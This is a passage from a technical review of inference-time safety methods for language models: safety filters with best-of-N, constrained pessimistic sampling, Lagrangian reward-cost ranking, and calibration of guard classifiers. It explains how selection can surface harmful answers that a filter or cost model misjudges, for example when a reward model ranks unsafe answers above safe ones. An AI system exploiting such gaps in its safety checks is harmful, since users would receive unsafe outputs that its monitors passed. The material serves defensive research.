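Wachi and colleagues also propose a safer selection rule called constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips the reward scores of the accepted answers to a fixed range of width R, then applies the chi-squared penalty from the previous section to those answers only. A larger penalty strength β keeps the choice closer to a uniform draw from the accepted answers.

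Let κ be the contamination, the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter. The guarantee is that, for every N, the chance of an unsafe selection is at most

κ + √((R/β) · κ · (1 − κ)).

In the simulation, κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, which gives a limit of about 34%. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit of 12.5%, because no accepted answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before, which is five times here. The measured rate was between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. With β = 0.02, it reached 15.2% at N = 8,192, because the rule then behaves much more like best-of-N.

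The guarantee only limits how much selection can amplify the rate of unsafe answers among those the filter accepts. If 9% of accepted answers are unsafe, a rule that stays close to the distribution of accepted answers will still return an unsafe one about 9% of the time.

This also explains the result with Skywork, where constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Skywork's top-ranked answers were safer than the average accepted answer. Plain best-of-N chose the top-ranked answer, while the pessimistic rule kept giving weight to lower-ranked answers, which were unsafe more often. The rule protects against a bad reward model, but with a good one it raises the rate of unsafe answers.

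### Putting safety into the ranking

A system can also use the safety score in the ranking itself, instead of only as a gate. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank candidates by

r − λc,

where r is the reward and c is a learned model's estimate of harm, called the cost. The multiplier λ sets how much reward an answer needs to make up for one extra unit of cost.

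They choose λ so that the average cost meets a budget. Each λ defines a distribution that multiplies the generator's probability of each answer by an exponential function of r − λc. They prove that raising λ never raises the average cost under this distribution, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the budget. They fitted λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each and used a cautious estimate from the upper end of its confidence interval. The table shows the method's results with best-of-20 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model; lower costs are safer.

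| Cost budget | λ | Average cost of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Budget can't be met |

The method narrowly met every feasible budget, so it gave up little more reward than necessary. Near −4.50, λ rises steeply because the generator produces few safer answers.

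Unlike a filter, the combined score uses differences in safety between accepted answers. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 treats safety scores of 0.951 and 0.999 alike, while the combined score favors the safer answer unless the other has enough extra reward. But the combined score sets no hard limit on harm. With λ = 0.6, an answer that the cost model rates five units more harmful than another still ranks above it if its reward is more than three units higher.

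A budget on average cost can also allow rare, severe harm. Suppose 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and 5% have a cost of +10. The average is −4.25, which meets a budget of −4. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a training method that compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and can give extra weight to the highest costs.

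A cost budget limits only what the cost model measures, even in a method described as "almost surely safe". *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) counts a response as safe if a learned model's estimate of its cost stays within a budget. If the cost model underestimates the cost of some harmful answers with high rewards, those answers will also score highly when reward and cost are combined, and drawing more samples will make the system more likely to find them.

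Evidence that the combined score makes answers safer is mixed. When λ rose from 0 to 0.6, a separate pair of Beaver models rated best-of-20 answers as much less harmful, but GPT-4o mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mini merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the Beaver evaluators may also share errors with the cost model used for selection, since they were trained on closely related data. The experiments used only 20 candidates per prompt, so they don't show whether the approach still works at large N.

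### What calibration can contribute

A safety threshold is meaningful only if the filter's scores are calibrated probabilities. Suppose returning an unsafe answer is 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The system should then withhold any answer with more than a 1/20 chance of being unsafe, which corresponds to a safety threshold of 0.95.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters on 12 datasets and found that they tend to be overconfident. When judging responses, Llama Guard 3 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 24.0%, and the best of the nine had 11.4%. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.95 would let through at most 5% unsafe answers, but the HarmBench classifier labelled 9.1% of the accepted answers unsafe before any ranking.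 Some of the gap may come from errors in the labels, since Liu and colleagues found that a HarmBench classifier was itself poorly calibrated.

Temperature scaling can correct much of the overconfidence. Hu fitted a single temperature for each of six general-purpose models used as filters, which reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With a temperature of 3, a raw safety score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, and an answer needs a raw score of 0.99985 to reach a corrected score of 0.95. Keeping the threshold at 0.95 after the correction therefore makes the filter much stricter, which reduces contamination if unsafe answers tend to have lower safety scores than safe ones.

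A stricter filter also rejects more safe answers, but drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes. If the filter accepts only 30% of candidates, a system that draws one candidate declines to answer 70% of the time. With 20 independent candidates, it declines less than 0.1% of the time.

A human reviewer needs to know how often the selected answers are safe. In the Llama Guard experiment, every returned answer had a safety score of at least 0.95, but at N = 256, only about 87% of the selected answers were safe with Beaver as the reward model, and about 93% with Skywork. The confidence a reviewer can justifiably have in a selected answer's safety therefore depends on the reward model and on N, even when the filter and the candidates are identical.

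Calibration alone isn't enough for abstention, because the system also has to identify which answers to withhold. Hu measured the error rate on the items left after a human took over the half on which each model was least confident. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had almost the same ECE (0.126 and 0.127), but the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen and only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, because OLMo was confident in many of its wrong answers. Temperature scaling couldn't have helped, since it doesn't change which items a model is least confident about.

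### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

Suppose a filter gives every accepted answer to a question a safety score of 0.99, and exactly 99% of those answers are safe, so the filter is perfectly calibrated on this question. If 100 candidates pass the filter and the reward model ranks unsafe answers above all safe ones, the system has a 63% chance of returning an unsafe answer. Recalibrating the reward model with a strictly increasing function would leave the same answer on top. Raising the filter's threshold wouldn't help either, because the safe and unsafe answers have the same safety score.

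If, at every reward level, at most 5% of the accepted answers to a question are unsafe, then the selected answer is unsafe at most 5% of the time for any N. This stronger property is a safety version of calibration within a task, which also holds after selection. Ordinary calibration tests don't check for it because they average over all reward levels.

A developer can look for violations by applying the earlier check on top-scoring candidates to the answers the filter accepts. If the accepted answers with the highest rewards are unsafe more often than the rest, the developer has to change which answers the system favours, for instance by using a different reward model, adding a safety term to the ranking or limiting selection.
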